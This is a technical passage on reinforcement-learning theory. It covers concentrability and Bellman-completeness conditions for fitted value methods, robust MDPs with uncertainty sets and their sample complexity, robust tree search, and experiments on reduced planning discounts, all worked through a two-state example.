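Munos's coefficient covers every sequence of policies, including ones no sensible planner would use. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example in which a planner chooses between two actions that have no later consequences. If the worse action makes up only 0.1% of the data, a good policy should be easy to find, because the rest of the data are about the better action. The coefficient is still at least 1,000, because it also covers the policy that always chooses the worse action.

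The proof cannot require coverage of good policies alone. Jamieson notes in lecture slides from the University of Washington that the data must cover the visits of both the optimal policy and the learned one. The learned policy is unknown in advance, and it may be bad if a few unlucky records make the worse action look good. Requiring coverage of every policy is a crude way to ensure that the data cover the learned one.

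Other algorithms have weaker requirements. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, ranked the coefficients by which can be finite when others are infinite. The values below are for the two-state example with 1% of the data from F.

| States that the data must cover | Coefficient | Algorithms with such a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All policies' future states, with extra weight on later steps | 72 | Approximate value iteration; standard approximate policy iteration |
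| All policies' future states, with ordinary discounting | 47 | Approximate policy iteration, with an extra logarithmic factor |
| The optimal policy's states, compared step by step | 1.01 | Policy search by dynamic programming |
| The optimal policy's total discounted visits | 1.01 | Conservative policy iteration; policy search by dynamic programming, with an extra logarithmic factor |

(The 72 differs from the 75 above because Scherrer's sum starts one step earlier.)

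The last two coefficients can differ greatly. Suppose the optimal policy moves through an endless row of states, one per step, and the data follow its discounted visits exactly. The last coefficient compares total visits with the data, so it is 1. The other coefficient makes the comparison at each step. At step $i$ the agent is in state $i$ with certainty, while the data contain that state with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^i$. The discounted ratio contributes 1 at every step, so this coefficient, which sums the contributions, is infinite.

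Policy search by dynamic programming builds a plan backwards, adding a new first action rule at each round and keeping all the old rules for later steps. The result resembles the cycling policies described earlier. Let $W_k$ be the value of following the last $k$ rules, and let $e_k$ be the amount by which the newest rule falls short of the best action before the older rules take over. Then

$$V^* - W_k \le \gamma P_{\pi^*}\left(V^* - W_{k-1}\right) + e_k.$$

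Only the optimal policy's transition matrix appears, because $W_k$ is the value of behaviour that the agent can carry out and so cannot exceed $V^*$. Fitted value iteration's estimates can be too high, and its proof has to account for those overestimates in the states that the greedy policies reach.

These better guarantees require more computation, data or memory. Conservative policy iteration mixes a small share of each new policy into the old one and may need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon$. It must also collect fresh data with its current policy. Policy search needs far fewer rounds but must store every rule. A compromise is to store only the last $m$ rules, which multiplies the worst coefficient in the bound by $\gamma^m$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is 0.35 for ten rules and 0.04 for thirty.

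Scherrer concluded that approximate value iteration should not be competitive with the best of these algorithms. He acknowledged that the ranking supports this only if all the algorithms can achieve the same error $\varepsilon$. In the running example, choosing correctly in A requires an estimate of what the risky action leads to. If the data contain nothing about F, the coefficient for the optimal policy is still 1, but $\varepsilon$ may be large.

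His simulations on about 800 small random MDPs matched the ranking. Standard approximate policy iteration tended to have the largest losses and varied most between runs, while policy search by dynamic programming gave the best results overall. The differences almost disappeared when transitions were very random, because every policy then visits much the same states.

### Why some coverage is necessary

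No algorithm can remove the need for coverage altogether. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that without restrictions on the environment, every algorithm can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon, even with the most favourable data distribution.

For example, an agent might make 20 left-or-right choices in a binary tree where one of the 1,048,576 endpoints pays slightly more on average than the rest. However the engineers distribute their data, some endpoint receives at most about one millionth of it, and some policy always reaches that endpoint, so the concentrability coefficient is at least a million. A data set of 10,000 trials leaves at least 99% of the endpoints untested.

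The proof extends this to every algorithm by comparing learners that explore with learners that work from fixed data. Transitions in the hard problems are known and deterministic, so an exploring learner can visit any state. It could therefore reproduce any data set and run any algorithm on it. Exploring learners need exponentially many trials on these problems, so Chen and Jiang argued that every learner that works from fixed data does too.

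This result is consistent with Munos's bound, because the coefficient is exponential in the horizon on these problems. It does not show that any particular application is hard, since most policies may visit the same few states in a real environment, as they do in the corridor and the very random MDPs.

### A second requirement, on the fitted functions

Fitted backups can fail even with good coverage. One example has two states and no rewards, so both true values are 0. The first state always leads to the second, which always leads back to itself. The planner must estimate the first state's value as $\theta$ and the second's as $2\theta$, so it can represent the true values exactly with $\theta = 0$.

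An exact backup at $\gamma = 0.9$ turns both values into $1.8\theta$. If the two states appear equally often in the data, the regression then picks the closest allowed pair, $1.08\theta$ and $2.16\theta$. Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1.08, and after 100 rounds it is about 2,200 times as large. The backup alone would shrink the largest error, and the regression alone would not increase the average error, but combining them increases both.

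The cause is that the backup of an allowed function is not always allowed. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, measured this mismatch by the inherent Bellman residual, which is the largest average error, over all allowed functions, that remains after the planner backs up a function and finds the best allowed fit to the result. Their bounds depend on this residual as well as on concentrability. In the example, the residual has no upper limit because it grows with $\theta$. Munos, in *Finite-Time Bounds for Sampling-Based Fitted Dynamic Programming*, explains two well-known examples of divergence the same way. When the residual is zero, the allowed functions are called Bellman complete.

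Adding functions to the class does not always reduce the residual, because the class must also fit the backup of each new function. Munos showed that the residual falls as the class grows if transitions and rewards vary smoothly with the state. A larger class also needs more data to avoid overfitting.

Chen and Jiang asked whether it is enough for the class to contain the optimal values, a weaker condition called realizability. They conjectured that, under this condition alone, no value-based method could learn from a reasonable amount of data, even with good coverage. They also proved that methods that learn a transition model can do so if the model class contains the true model.

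Two years later, Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, avoided the conjectured barrier by requiring stronger coverage. Their algorithm compares candidate value functions two at a time. It groups state-action pairs that share the same rounded value under each of the two functions, then fits a single value to each group. Grouped values are stable under repeated backups, unlike those in the $\theta$ example. Every wrong function is eventually compared with the correct one, and that comparison reveals its error.

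The guarantee requires every action to be common in the data, and every transition probability to be at most a fixed multiple of the next state's share of the data. If $\varepsilon_F$ is the largest error of the best candidate and $C$ combines the two coverage conditions, the loss from imperfect candidates is at most

$$\frac{(4 + 8\sqrt{C})\,\varepsilon_F}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the two-state example, with data spread evenly over states and actions, $C = 4$ and the bound is $2{,}000\,\varepsilon_F$. Halving the additional error from limited data takes 16 times as much data. The algorithm also has to compare every pair of candidate value functions, so it is better suited to choosing among a few of them than to training a new one.

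### Large errors in places that policies rarely reach

Errors in states that no policy visits often should do little harm. Suppose a function class has its largest error, 1, in a state that no policy reaches with probability above 0.001. That state adds at most 0.001 to the average error under any policy. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) calls misspecification globally bounded when the largest error is limited, and locally bounded when the average error under any policy is limited.

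They studied a learner that collects its own data over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Let $d$ measure the complexity of the function class and $\zeta$ the local limit on its error. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the total regret is

$$\mathrm{poly}(dH)\left(\sqrt{K} + K\zeta\right),$$

where poly stands for some polynomial. The regret per episode falls towards a level proportional to $\zeta$, and a large error in a rarely visited state does not prevent this. The result covers methods that fit values and methods that fit transition models. They also gave a version that does not need to know $\zeta$ in advance.

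Earlier guarantees of this kind applied mainly to methods that search for a policy directly and measure its value with new trials. Those methods tolerate local errors but need more data. To reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the best of them need a number of samples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for methods based on values or models. Making the result ten times as accurate therefore takes a thousand times as much data instead of a hundred times.

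The algorithm keeps a set of functions that fit the past data reasonably well and acts on the most optimistic one. The set is wide enough to include the best available approximation. Earlier proofs used the fact that optimistic values never fall far below the true ones in any state, but this fails when errors can be large in some states. Li and Yang proved that the optimistic values still don't fall far below the true ones on average over the states that the optimal policy visits, which is enough to bound the regret.

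Their condition is stronger than a small average error over the data, because it requires a small average error under every relevant policy. Munos derived this property from good data coverage. An error of 1 in state F violates the condition, because the risky policy spends 47% of its discounted time there, which makes the average error under that policy at least 0.47.

### Reweighting the data for one policy

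Evaluating a single policy is easier than choosing among many, because the states and actions it will visit do not change during the computation. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q Evaluation Without Bellman Completeness via Stationary Weighting*, used this fact to remove the requirement that the functions be Bellman complete. Their method still fits each backup by regression, but weights each record by how common its state and action are in the policy's long-run behaviour relative to the data.

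These weights work because the long-run distribution is stationary: one more step under the policy leaves it unchanged. A backup averages the errors of the next states and multiplies them by $\gamma$. Since the next states follow the same distribution, the root-mean-square error shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$. A regression with the same weights preserves this reduction if any mixture of two allowed functions is also allowed. In the $\theta$ example, the long-run distribution puts all the weight on the second state. One round then gives $0.9\theta$ instead of $1.08\theta$, so the values converge to the correct answer.

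In general, the estimates converge to a function whose error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the best allowed function, or ten times at $\gamma = 0.9$. Both errors are averages over the long-run distribution. Finite data and imperfect weights add more error.

The method keeps the requirement for coverage, because no weight can make up for states that the data never contain. It also needs good estimates of the weights, which van der Laan and Kallus describe as difficult to obtain with flexible functions such as neural networks. They show that if every weight is within a fraction $\eta$ of its correct value, the shrinking factor is at most

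$$\gamma\sqrt{\frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta}}.$$

This guarantees convergence if the weights are accurate to within about 10% at $\gamma = 0.9$, or to within 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Errors in the weights matter less when the functions are nearly Bellman complete.

The experiments tested the idea with exact weights, avoiding the difficulty of estimating them. One set used random problems with 100 states and four actions, where the allowed functions included the correct values but were not Bellman complete. Ordinary fitted evaluation diverged exponentially at discount factors above about 0.92, while the weighted version still converged. At lower discount factors, the weighted version was sometimes slightly worse because large weights on rare records add noise.

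Long-run weights are a poor choice for a system that can fail permanently. Under the always-risky policy, the two-state system ends up in F, so A receives no weight. The guarantee then doesn't limit the error in the estimate for A, which is needed to compare the risky action with the safe one.

Weighting by discounted occupancy avoids this, because the policy spends 53% of its discounted time in A. If states are drawn from that distribution, one step under the policy makes any state at most $1/\gamma$ times as common. Each backup therefore still shrinks the root-mean-square error, but the guaranteed factor is $\sqrt{\gamma}$, or 0.95 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

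## Proofs about planning for the worst model in a set

Engineers who know only that $p$ lies between 0.05 and 0.10 can plan with one number from that range and rely on the earlier bounds if it is wrong. Robust planning is instead used to find the policy that earns the most if the worst model in the whole range is the true one.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition models in place of a single one. The worst-case value of a policy is its lowest value under any model in the set:

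$$V^\pi_{\text{rob}}(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V^\pi_P(s).$$

The planner tries to maximize this number, as if an opponent will see the policy and then pick the model in which it performs worst.

Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973. The usual method came three decades later, when Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended value iteration to them. Each robust backup uses the worst next-state probabilities for the current values:

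$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_k(s') \right].$$

This formula lets the opponent choose the probabilities for each state-action pair independently. A set that allows this is called (s,a)-rectangular.

Nilim and El Ghaoui compared an opponent who must choose one model and keep it with an opponent who may choose a new one at every step. With discounting and an infinite horizon, the best worst-case value is the same against both. The robust plan's worst-case guarantee therefore also holds in an environment that keeps changing, as long as it stays within the set, even if the planner never notices the changes or replans.

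### Why robust backups converge

The earlier proof that backups converge compared two value functions under the same transition probabilities. Here the opponent may choose different probabilities for each function, so the proof needs one more step.

Let $D$ be the largest gap between two value functions $U$ and $V$. For a given action in a given state, the averages of $U$ and $V$ under the probabilities that are worst for $V$ differ by at most $D$. The worst average of $U$ is no higher than its average under these probabilities, so it exceeds the worst average of $V$ by at most $D$. Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives the same limit in the other direction. The rest of the proof is unchanged and shows that each robust backup shrinks the largest gap by at least the factor $\gamma$.

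Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, proved this for robust backups that also penalise a policy for differing from a reference policy. They then derived the bound for truncation and backup errors, with the same constants as for an exact model. Every value in the bound is a worst-case value, so it limits how far a policy's worst-case value falls short of the best possible worst-case value, but does not directly limit the performance loss in the true environment.

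The two tests on the last change also hold here, because they depend only on the contraction and on the fact that adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to every worst-case average.

### The example with a range of probabilities

In the two-state example with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.10, state A is always worth more than F, so the opponent always picks 0.10. Robust value iteration therefore produces the same numbers as ordinary value iteration with $p = 0.10$. It picks risky after eight backups and safe from the ninth on.

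| | Risky, after 8 backups | Safe, after convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed value within the set | 4.473 | 6 |
| Value at $p = 0.05$ | 6.897 | 6 |
| Value at $p = 0.10$ | 5.263 | 6 |
| Value at $p = 0.15$ | 4.255 | 6 |

Stopping the planner early still gives a valid guarantee. As in interval iteration, values computed from a starting guess of 0 are a lower bound on what their greedy policy earns. One robust backup of $V_8$ under its greedy policy gives $V_9$, so the policy's worst-case value is at least $V_9$, which is 4.473 in A. The actual worst-case value is 5.263.

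The guarantee depends on the set containing the true $p$. At $p = 0.15$ the risky policy is worth only 4.255, and the guarantee fails for any $p$ above 0.137. Converged planning happens to avoid this problem because the safe action does not depend on $p$.

If $p$ is really 0.05, the converged policy gives up 0.897 by being cautious. The risky policy loses at most 0.737 anywhere in the set, at $p = 0.10$. Engineers who wanted to minimise the largest possible loss would therefore choose risky. Robust planning chooses safe because it instead maximises the lowest value.

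Even so, robust planning limits the performance loss if the true model $M$ is in the set. In $M$, the converged robust policy earns at least its worst-case value over the set. That value is at least as high as the worst-case value of $M$'s best policy, because the planner chose the policy with the highest worst-case value. By the simulation lemma, the best policy's worst-case value is below its value in $M$ by at most one evaluation bound, computed using the distance from $M$ to the farthest model in the set. The robust policy's loss is therefore at most that bound. Planning with a single wrong model required two evaluation bounds, because that model could also overestimate the chosen policy's value.

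For the range from 0.05 to 0.10, this gives at most 3.10. A planner that used only the midpoint, 0.075, would have a bound of 3.67. The robust bound is lower even though the farthest model in the set can be twice as far from the truth as the midpoint.

A robust plan can also leave the planner uncertain about $p$, because the safe action reveals nothing about it. The worst-case criterion assigns no value to an experiment, because it might reveal that $p$ is 0.10.

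### What rectangularity costs

Rectangularity makes the computation possible, but it can give the opponent too much freedom. Suppose a route crosses ten bridges, and exactly one of them, though we don't know which, fails on 10% of crossings. The chance of getting across all ten is 0.9. A rectangular set treats each bridge separately, so all ten can be weak at once, and the worst-case chance falls to $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

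The bridges are separate states, but a similar problem arises between actions in the same state, where planners can address it. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets in which the opponent still chooses separately for each state but has one budget for all the actions in that state.

The difference appears if the risky action is replaced by two versions, Left and Right. Each pays 1 and leads to F with probability 0.04, and the opponent can add a total of 0.06 to these two probabilities. An (s,a)-rectangular planner assumes each action can receive the full 0.06, so it evaluates both at $p = 0.10$ and picks safe, which is worth 6. But if the agent tosses a fair coin between Left and Right at every step, the average probability of moving to F is 0.07 however the opponent divides the 0.06. This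 policy is worth 6.135 in the worst case.

The agent needs the coin. If it always chose Left, the opponent would spend everything on Left and the value would fall to 5.263. Ho and colleagues point out that every optimal policy in such problems may be randomised, whereas an (s,a)-rectangular problem always has a deterministic optimal policy.

Without any rectangularity, finding the worst case of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The best policy may also depend on the whole history. According to a cited 2024 result, the two kinds of rectangularity are essentially the only structures that allow dynamic programming for arbitrary rewards.

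### Ranges learned from data

The range usually comes from trials. A 95% confidence interval is a rule that produces a range containing the true $p$ for 95% of possible data sets. If the range contains the true $p$, every policy's true value is at least its worst-case value over the range, even if the engineers picked the policy after looking at the same data.

Suppose they run 200 trials of the risky action and use the standard interval, the observed frequency plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The robust planner takes the risky action only if the top of the interval is below 0.074, which requires nine falls or fewer. A planner that uses only the observed frequency takes it with up to 14 falls.

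| True $p$ | Planner | Chance of the wrong action | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | observed frequency | 7.8% | 0.070 |
| 0.05 | robust | 54.5% | 0.489 |
| 0.10 | observed frequency | 9.3% | 0.069 |
| 0.10 | robust | 0.4% | 0.003 |

The robust planner almost never takes a dangerous gamble, but it rejects a good one more than half the time. More data narrows the interval, so the planner rejects fewer good gambles.

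The set contains the true model only if every interval contains the true probability. If a model has 1,000 state-action pairs with one uncertain probability each, and each probability has its own 95% interval, about 50 of the intervals will miss the true value. To be 95% sure that none misses, the engineers need intervals about twice as wide, or about four times as much data for the same width.

The shape of the set also matters. Nilim and El Ghaoui warned that separate intervals for each probability can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and make policies very conservative. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states, half worth 10 and half worth 0, and is tried 10,000 times. The observed average value is then accurate to about 0.1. But if each next state has its own interval, wide enough that all 100 hold together with 95% confidence, the worst model in the set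 can have every error in the harmful direction at once, which lowers the average by about 1.7.

Nilim and El Ghaoui instead include every model under which the observed data would be reasonably likely. This set excludes most combinations of extreme errors and, in this example, limits the drop to about 0.55. That is still several times the real error in the average, because the set has to cover all 100 probabilities and not only the one combination that matters here.

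Their sets use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{s'} P(s') \log \frac{P(s')}{Q(s')}.$$

The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose the true $p$ is 0.10 but 20 trials happen to produce no falls, which has a probability of 0.12. If the engineers put the observed frequencies in the second place, any model with a positive chance of a fall is infinitely far away. The set then contains only $p = 0$ however large they make it, and the robust planner confidently takes the risky action. With the observed frequencies in the first place, as in the likelihood-based set, the usual 95% threshold allows $p$ up to 0.092, and the planner picks safe. (That threshold is only approximate with 20 trials, and it still excludes the true value. An exact one-sided 95% limit would be 0.139.)

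### How much data robust planning needs

Robust planning changes the target, so it also changes how much data a planner needs to get close to it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, compared the two kinds of planning when engineers can sample every state and action equally often. Ordinary planning with $S$ states and $A$ actions needs on the order of

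$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, up to logarithmic factors.

They first considered sets that contain every model within a total variation distance $\sigma$ of the true sampled process. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value, a planner then needs on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max(1-\gamma,\,\sigma)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

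samples, which is never more than ordinary planning needs. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is about a tenth as much. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better.

The planner needs less data because the opponent in such a set can send the system to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, whatever the agent does. An advantage therefore lasts only about $1/\sigma$ steps, and the worst-case values of any two states differ by at most about 10 in this example, where ordinary values can differ by 100. With this smaller range, the same error in the probabilities does less damage. However, the reduction in data is possible only because the planner is aiming for a lower value.

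The result reverses for sets based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. With a set of size $\sigma = 1$, robust planning needs about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data as ordinary planning, or about 100 times as much at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The two-state example suggests why. If the sampled process has fall probability $p_0$, the worst one in a chi-squared set is

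$$p_0 + \sqrt{\sigma\, p_0(1-p_0)}.$$

At $\sigma = 1$, a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.11 in the worst case, and a probability of 0.0025 becomes 0.05. A small error in the estimated probability of a rare event therefore becomes a large error in its worst-case probability. Near $p_0 = 0.01$, estimating the worst-case probability as accurately as $p_0$ takes about 35 times as much data. With total variation, the opponent adds the same $\sigma$ to any small $p_0$, so the error doesn't grow.

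*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of all models $P$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P^0)$ at most $\delta$, where $P^0$ is the sampled process. (This $\delta$ is the size of the set, not the backup error.) The results also depend on $p_\wedge$, the smallest positive transition probability in $P^0$. Robust planning needs about as much data as ordinary planning when the set is very small, but it can need far more when the set is of moderate size. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 1$, the paper's lower bound is a few hundred times the requirement for ordinary planning, ignoring constants and logarithms.

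Once $\delta$ reaches $\log(1/p_\wedge)$, the opponent can make the worst possible next state certain. In the example with $p_0 = 0.05$, this happens at $\delta = 3.0$, where the planner treats every risky action as a sure fall. The planner then needs to know only which next states are possible, not their exact probabilities. This takes on the order of $SA/p_\wedge$ samples, enough to see each possible state at least once, and the number does not depend on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. In the example, 60 trials have a 95% chance of including at least one fall.

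Wang and colleagues also separated the error caused by limited data from the error caused by stopping planning early. They used the earlier three-part split for a single wrong model, but with worst-case values throughout. The planning error after $T$ backups is at most $2\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)^2$, which falls below 0.1 after 73 backups at $\gamma = 0.9$ and after 1,215 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The two evaluation errors shrink only as the inverse square root of the amount of data. Wang and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed still differ for some set sizes, and they ran no simulations.

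### Data from another process

All of these guarantees assume that the data come from the process at the centre of the set. If engineers collect data on a test bench and the policy then runs in a factory, a 95% interval built from those data covers only the test bench.

The repair is simple if the difference between the two processes can be bounded. If the estimate is within $a$ of the test-bench probability, and the test-bench probability is within $b$ of the factory's, then the estimate is within $a + b$ of the factory's. More data reduces $a$ but does not reduce $b$.

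Suppose the test bench has $p = 0.05$ and the estimate is exactly right. If the factory were identical to the bench, about 315 trials would bring the top of the interval below 0.074 and justify the risky action. Allowing for a difference of 0.02 in $p$ between them raises the number to about 11,000. Allowing for a difference of 0.03 makes the safe action the robust choice however much data the engineers collect.

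Data can also come from the right environment but the wrong policy. Shi and colleagues showed that when existing records cover state-action pairs unevenly, $1/\mu_{\min}$ replaces the number of pairs, $SA$, in their upper bounds, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the rarest pair's share of the data. If that pair makes up 0.1% of the records, the upper bound on the data needed is the same as for 1,000 pairs covered evenly.

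When some action never appears in the records, $\mu_{\min}$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. A robust planner can still act sensibly if its set reflects the missing data. If the records come only from a policy that always chooses the safe action, the set for $p$ is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The worst case for the risky action is then a certain fall, so the planner chooses the safe action. In the first section, the fitted value function instead gave F an unsupported value of 2, which led to the risky action.

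### Guarding against merged states

Simplifying a large problem, for example by merging similar states, can also introduce model error. Ho and colleagues cite 2014 work by Petrik and Subramanian that uses robust MDPs to guard against this error.

Suppose a machine is either new, with a fall probability of 0.02, or worn, with a fall probability of 0.12. A planner that merges the two conditions with equal weight uses a fall probability of 0.07, picks the risky action, and predicts a value of 6.135. A machine that is already worn, and stays worn, earns only 4.808 under this policy and loses 1.192.

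The robust version lets the opponent choose which member of the group the system is in. The planner then uses 0.12 and picks the safe action. This protects worn machines but gives up the extra reward the risky action would earn on new ones. Splitting the group would be better for both, if the planner can handle the larger model.

### Inexact robust backups

In a robust backup, the planner must solve an extra optimisation problem to find the worst probabilities before it can compare actions. For their KL sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduced this problem to a search over a single number. The planner repeatedly halves the search range until the answer is close enough. They concluded that robustness adds practically no computation to planning. If the set is instead a list of $K$ models, the planner tries them all, and each backup takes about $K$ times as long.

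Budgets shared between actions are harder to handle, since the agent may want to randomise. The method of Ho and colleagues also works by halving. It takes a candidate value for the state and computes, for each action, how much of the budget the opponent would need to push that action's score down to the candidate. The true value is no higher than the candidate if the total fits within the budget, and higher otherwise.

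In the example with Left and Right, suppose the proposal is 6.135 and A already has this value. Safe scores 6.12, which is already below the proposal, so the opponent doesn't need to add any danger there. Left and Right each need an extra danger of 0.03. These add up to the whole budget of 0.06, which confirms the value.

For sets based on a weighted L1 distance, one round of backups takes on the order of $AS^2\log S$ steps, compared with $AS^3\log S$ for the best earlier method and $AS^2$ for an ordinary round of backups. The new method is also reported to be several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers.

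Each robust backup has a small error because the halving never gives an exact answer. For some sets, the exact answer may be an irrational number, which a computer cannot store exactly. By the bound of Mankowitz and colleagues, an error of 0.0001 per backup adds at most 0.018 to the loss in worst-case value at $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting from a range of 0 to 10, the planner reaches this accuracy in 17 halvings. The planner can control this error by choosing the number of halvings, unlike the error of a fitted function.

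### Robust tree search

When there are too many states for a full round of backups, a planner can instead look ahead from just the current state. It builds a tree of possible futures from sampled outcomes, picks an action, and starts again from the next state. The unexplored branches are a new source of error, and in a robust problem they may contain the outcomes that the opponent would choose.

Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, describe two recent methods for planning against the worst model in a set. Robust Sparse Sampling, by Shazman and colleagues, guarantees a good action with high probability, and the computation it needs does not depend on the number of states. But its tree grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and ten sampled outcomes for each, a tree ten steps deep has about 10 trillion endpoints.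 A method by Dam and colleagues searches more selectively but still needs the full list of states to find the worst probabilities.

Massas and Indelman's own method uses only the sampled part of the tree and tracks the missing probability instead of rescaling the probabilities of the sampled outcomes to add up to 1. The missing probability belongs to unexplored futures, where the reward at each step is between the lowest and highest possible.

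Take the always-risky policy over five steps without discounting, with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.10, and suppose the tree so far contains only futures in which the machine survives. In the worst case, the expected reward from these futures is

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.095.$$

The probabilities of being in the tree at each step add up to 4.095, so 0.905 of the five steps is missing. The missing part earns between 0 and 0.905, so the worst-case value of always-risky lies between 4.095 and 5. Always-safe earns exactly 3, so the lower bound is enough to show that always-risky is better over this short horizon, even though the planner has never sampled a fall. Once the tree includes F, the missing probability drops to zero and both bounds equal 4.095.

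These bounds hold throughout planning, so the planner can stop at any time and still have a guarantee. They never loosen as the tree grows, and they don't carry a confidence level, because the planner can calculate exactly how much probability is missing. They assume that the true model is in the set. Bounds on the value of a fixed policy hold for sets of any shape, but bounding the best possible value requires rectangularity. The method's version of rectangularity gives the opponent a separate choice after every possible history.

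### Robust planning with neural networks

Mankowitz and colleagues applied the robust backup to simulated robots, using three simulators as the set of models. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the simulators had poles of different lengths. The agent gathered experience in one simulator. In each update, the algorithm computed the next state in all three and used the one with the lowest estimated value. A softer version used the average of the three values.

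When outcomes are random, taking the worst of three sampled states is more pessimistic than taking the worst of three averages. For example, if the probability of a fall is $p = 0.05$ in one simulator and $p = 0.10$ in another, and the planner draws one independent sample from each, at least one sample is a fall with probability 0.145. The planner would therefore behave as if $p$ were 0.145. This problem disappears when each simulator is deterministic.

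They tested the policies on nine tasks with bodies the agents had not seen in training, and reported that both robust versions outperformed ordinary training. The ordinary agent still did worse when given many more samples, and more varied ones. The theory explains little of this success. At their discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the largest backup error by 19,800, and training a network does not control that error. Some of the tests also lay well outside the set, where a worst-case guarantee no longer applies. The walking robots trained with thighs of 0.225 to 0.25 metres and were tested with thighs of 0.35 to 0.40 metres.

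## Experiments on small problems with known optimal policies

Several experiments test whether a planner with a wrong model does better when it plans less far ahead. They measure the true performance loss on MDPs small enough to solve exactly.

### Fewer policies to overfit

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, planned with a discount factor $\check\gamma$ smaller than the $\gamma$ that defines the problem, but still measured the loss with $\gamma$. Planning with the smaller factor can reduce the loss when the model comes from limited data, though not when the model is right. It helps by limiting what Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call planner overfitting. The planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model, and when it has many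 policies to choose from, some score well only because of errors in the data.

If the rewards are fixed but the transition probabilities can take any values, a smaller planning discount leaves fewer policies that could be optimal. At $\check\gamma = 0$ only immediate rewards count, so without ties only one policy can be optimal. In the two-state example this holds for any planning discount below 0.4, because the risky action would be worth 1 even if it always led to F, and always-safe would be worth less than 1. Above 0.4 either action can be optimal, depending on $p$.

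Jiang and colleagues proved that raising the discount never removes a policy from the set of candidates, meaning those that are optimal for some transition probabilities. For example, a policy that is optimal at a discount of 0.5 is also optimal at 0.9 if the process is slowed so that at each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.889 and otherwise moves as before. This is because every policy's value in the slowed process is five times its old value. They also showed that with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the set contains at least $A^{S-2}$ policies once the discount is high enough, unless every state offers the same highest reward. For ten states and two actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

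Their bound combines this count with the cost of ignoring the future. With known rewards and $n$ samples of each state-action pair, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\eta$, at most

$$\frac{\gamma-\check\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\check\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\check\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_{\check\gamma}|}{\eta}},$$

where $|\Pi_{\check\gamma}|$ is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the cost of planning with the wrong discount in a correct model, and it falls to zero as $\check\gamma$ approaches $\gamma$. The second covers the errors in the model. It grows with $\check\gamma$ and shrinks with more data, so the bound is often lowest at an intermediate discount.

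The discount that minimises the bound can be a poor choice. In the two-state example with 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, the bound is lowest at a planning discount of about 0.79. A planner with that discount takes the risky action whenever its estimate of $p$ is below about 0.18. If the true $p$ is 0.10, it almost certainly loses 0.737. A planner with the true discount of 0.9 would choose the wrong action in fewer than 1% of cases.

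### Tests on random problems

To measure the actual loss, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Each action led to five randomly chosen states with random probabilities, and average rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true discount factor was 0.99. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories of ten random actions). These sizes gave an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair. They used the observed transition frequencies and average rewards as the model and solved it exactly for eleven planning discounts from 0 to 0.99.

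The loss was lowest at an intermediate discount, and the best discount rose with the amount of data. Averaged over all MDPs, the best discount was between 0.4 and 0.65. It also rose with the amount of data in almost every individual MDP.

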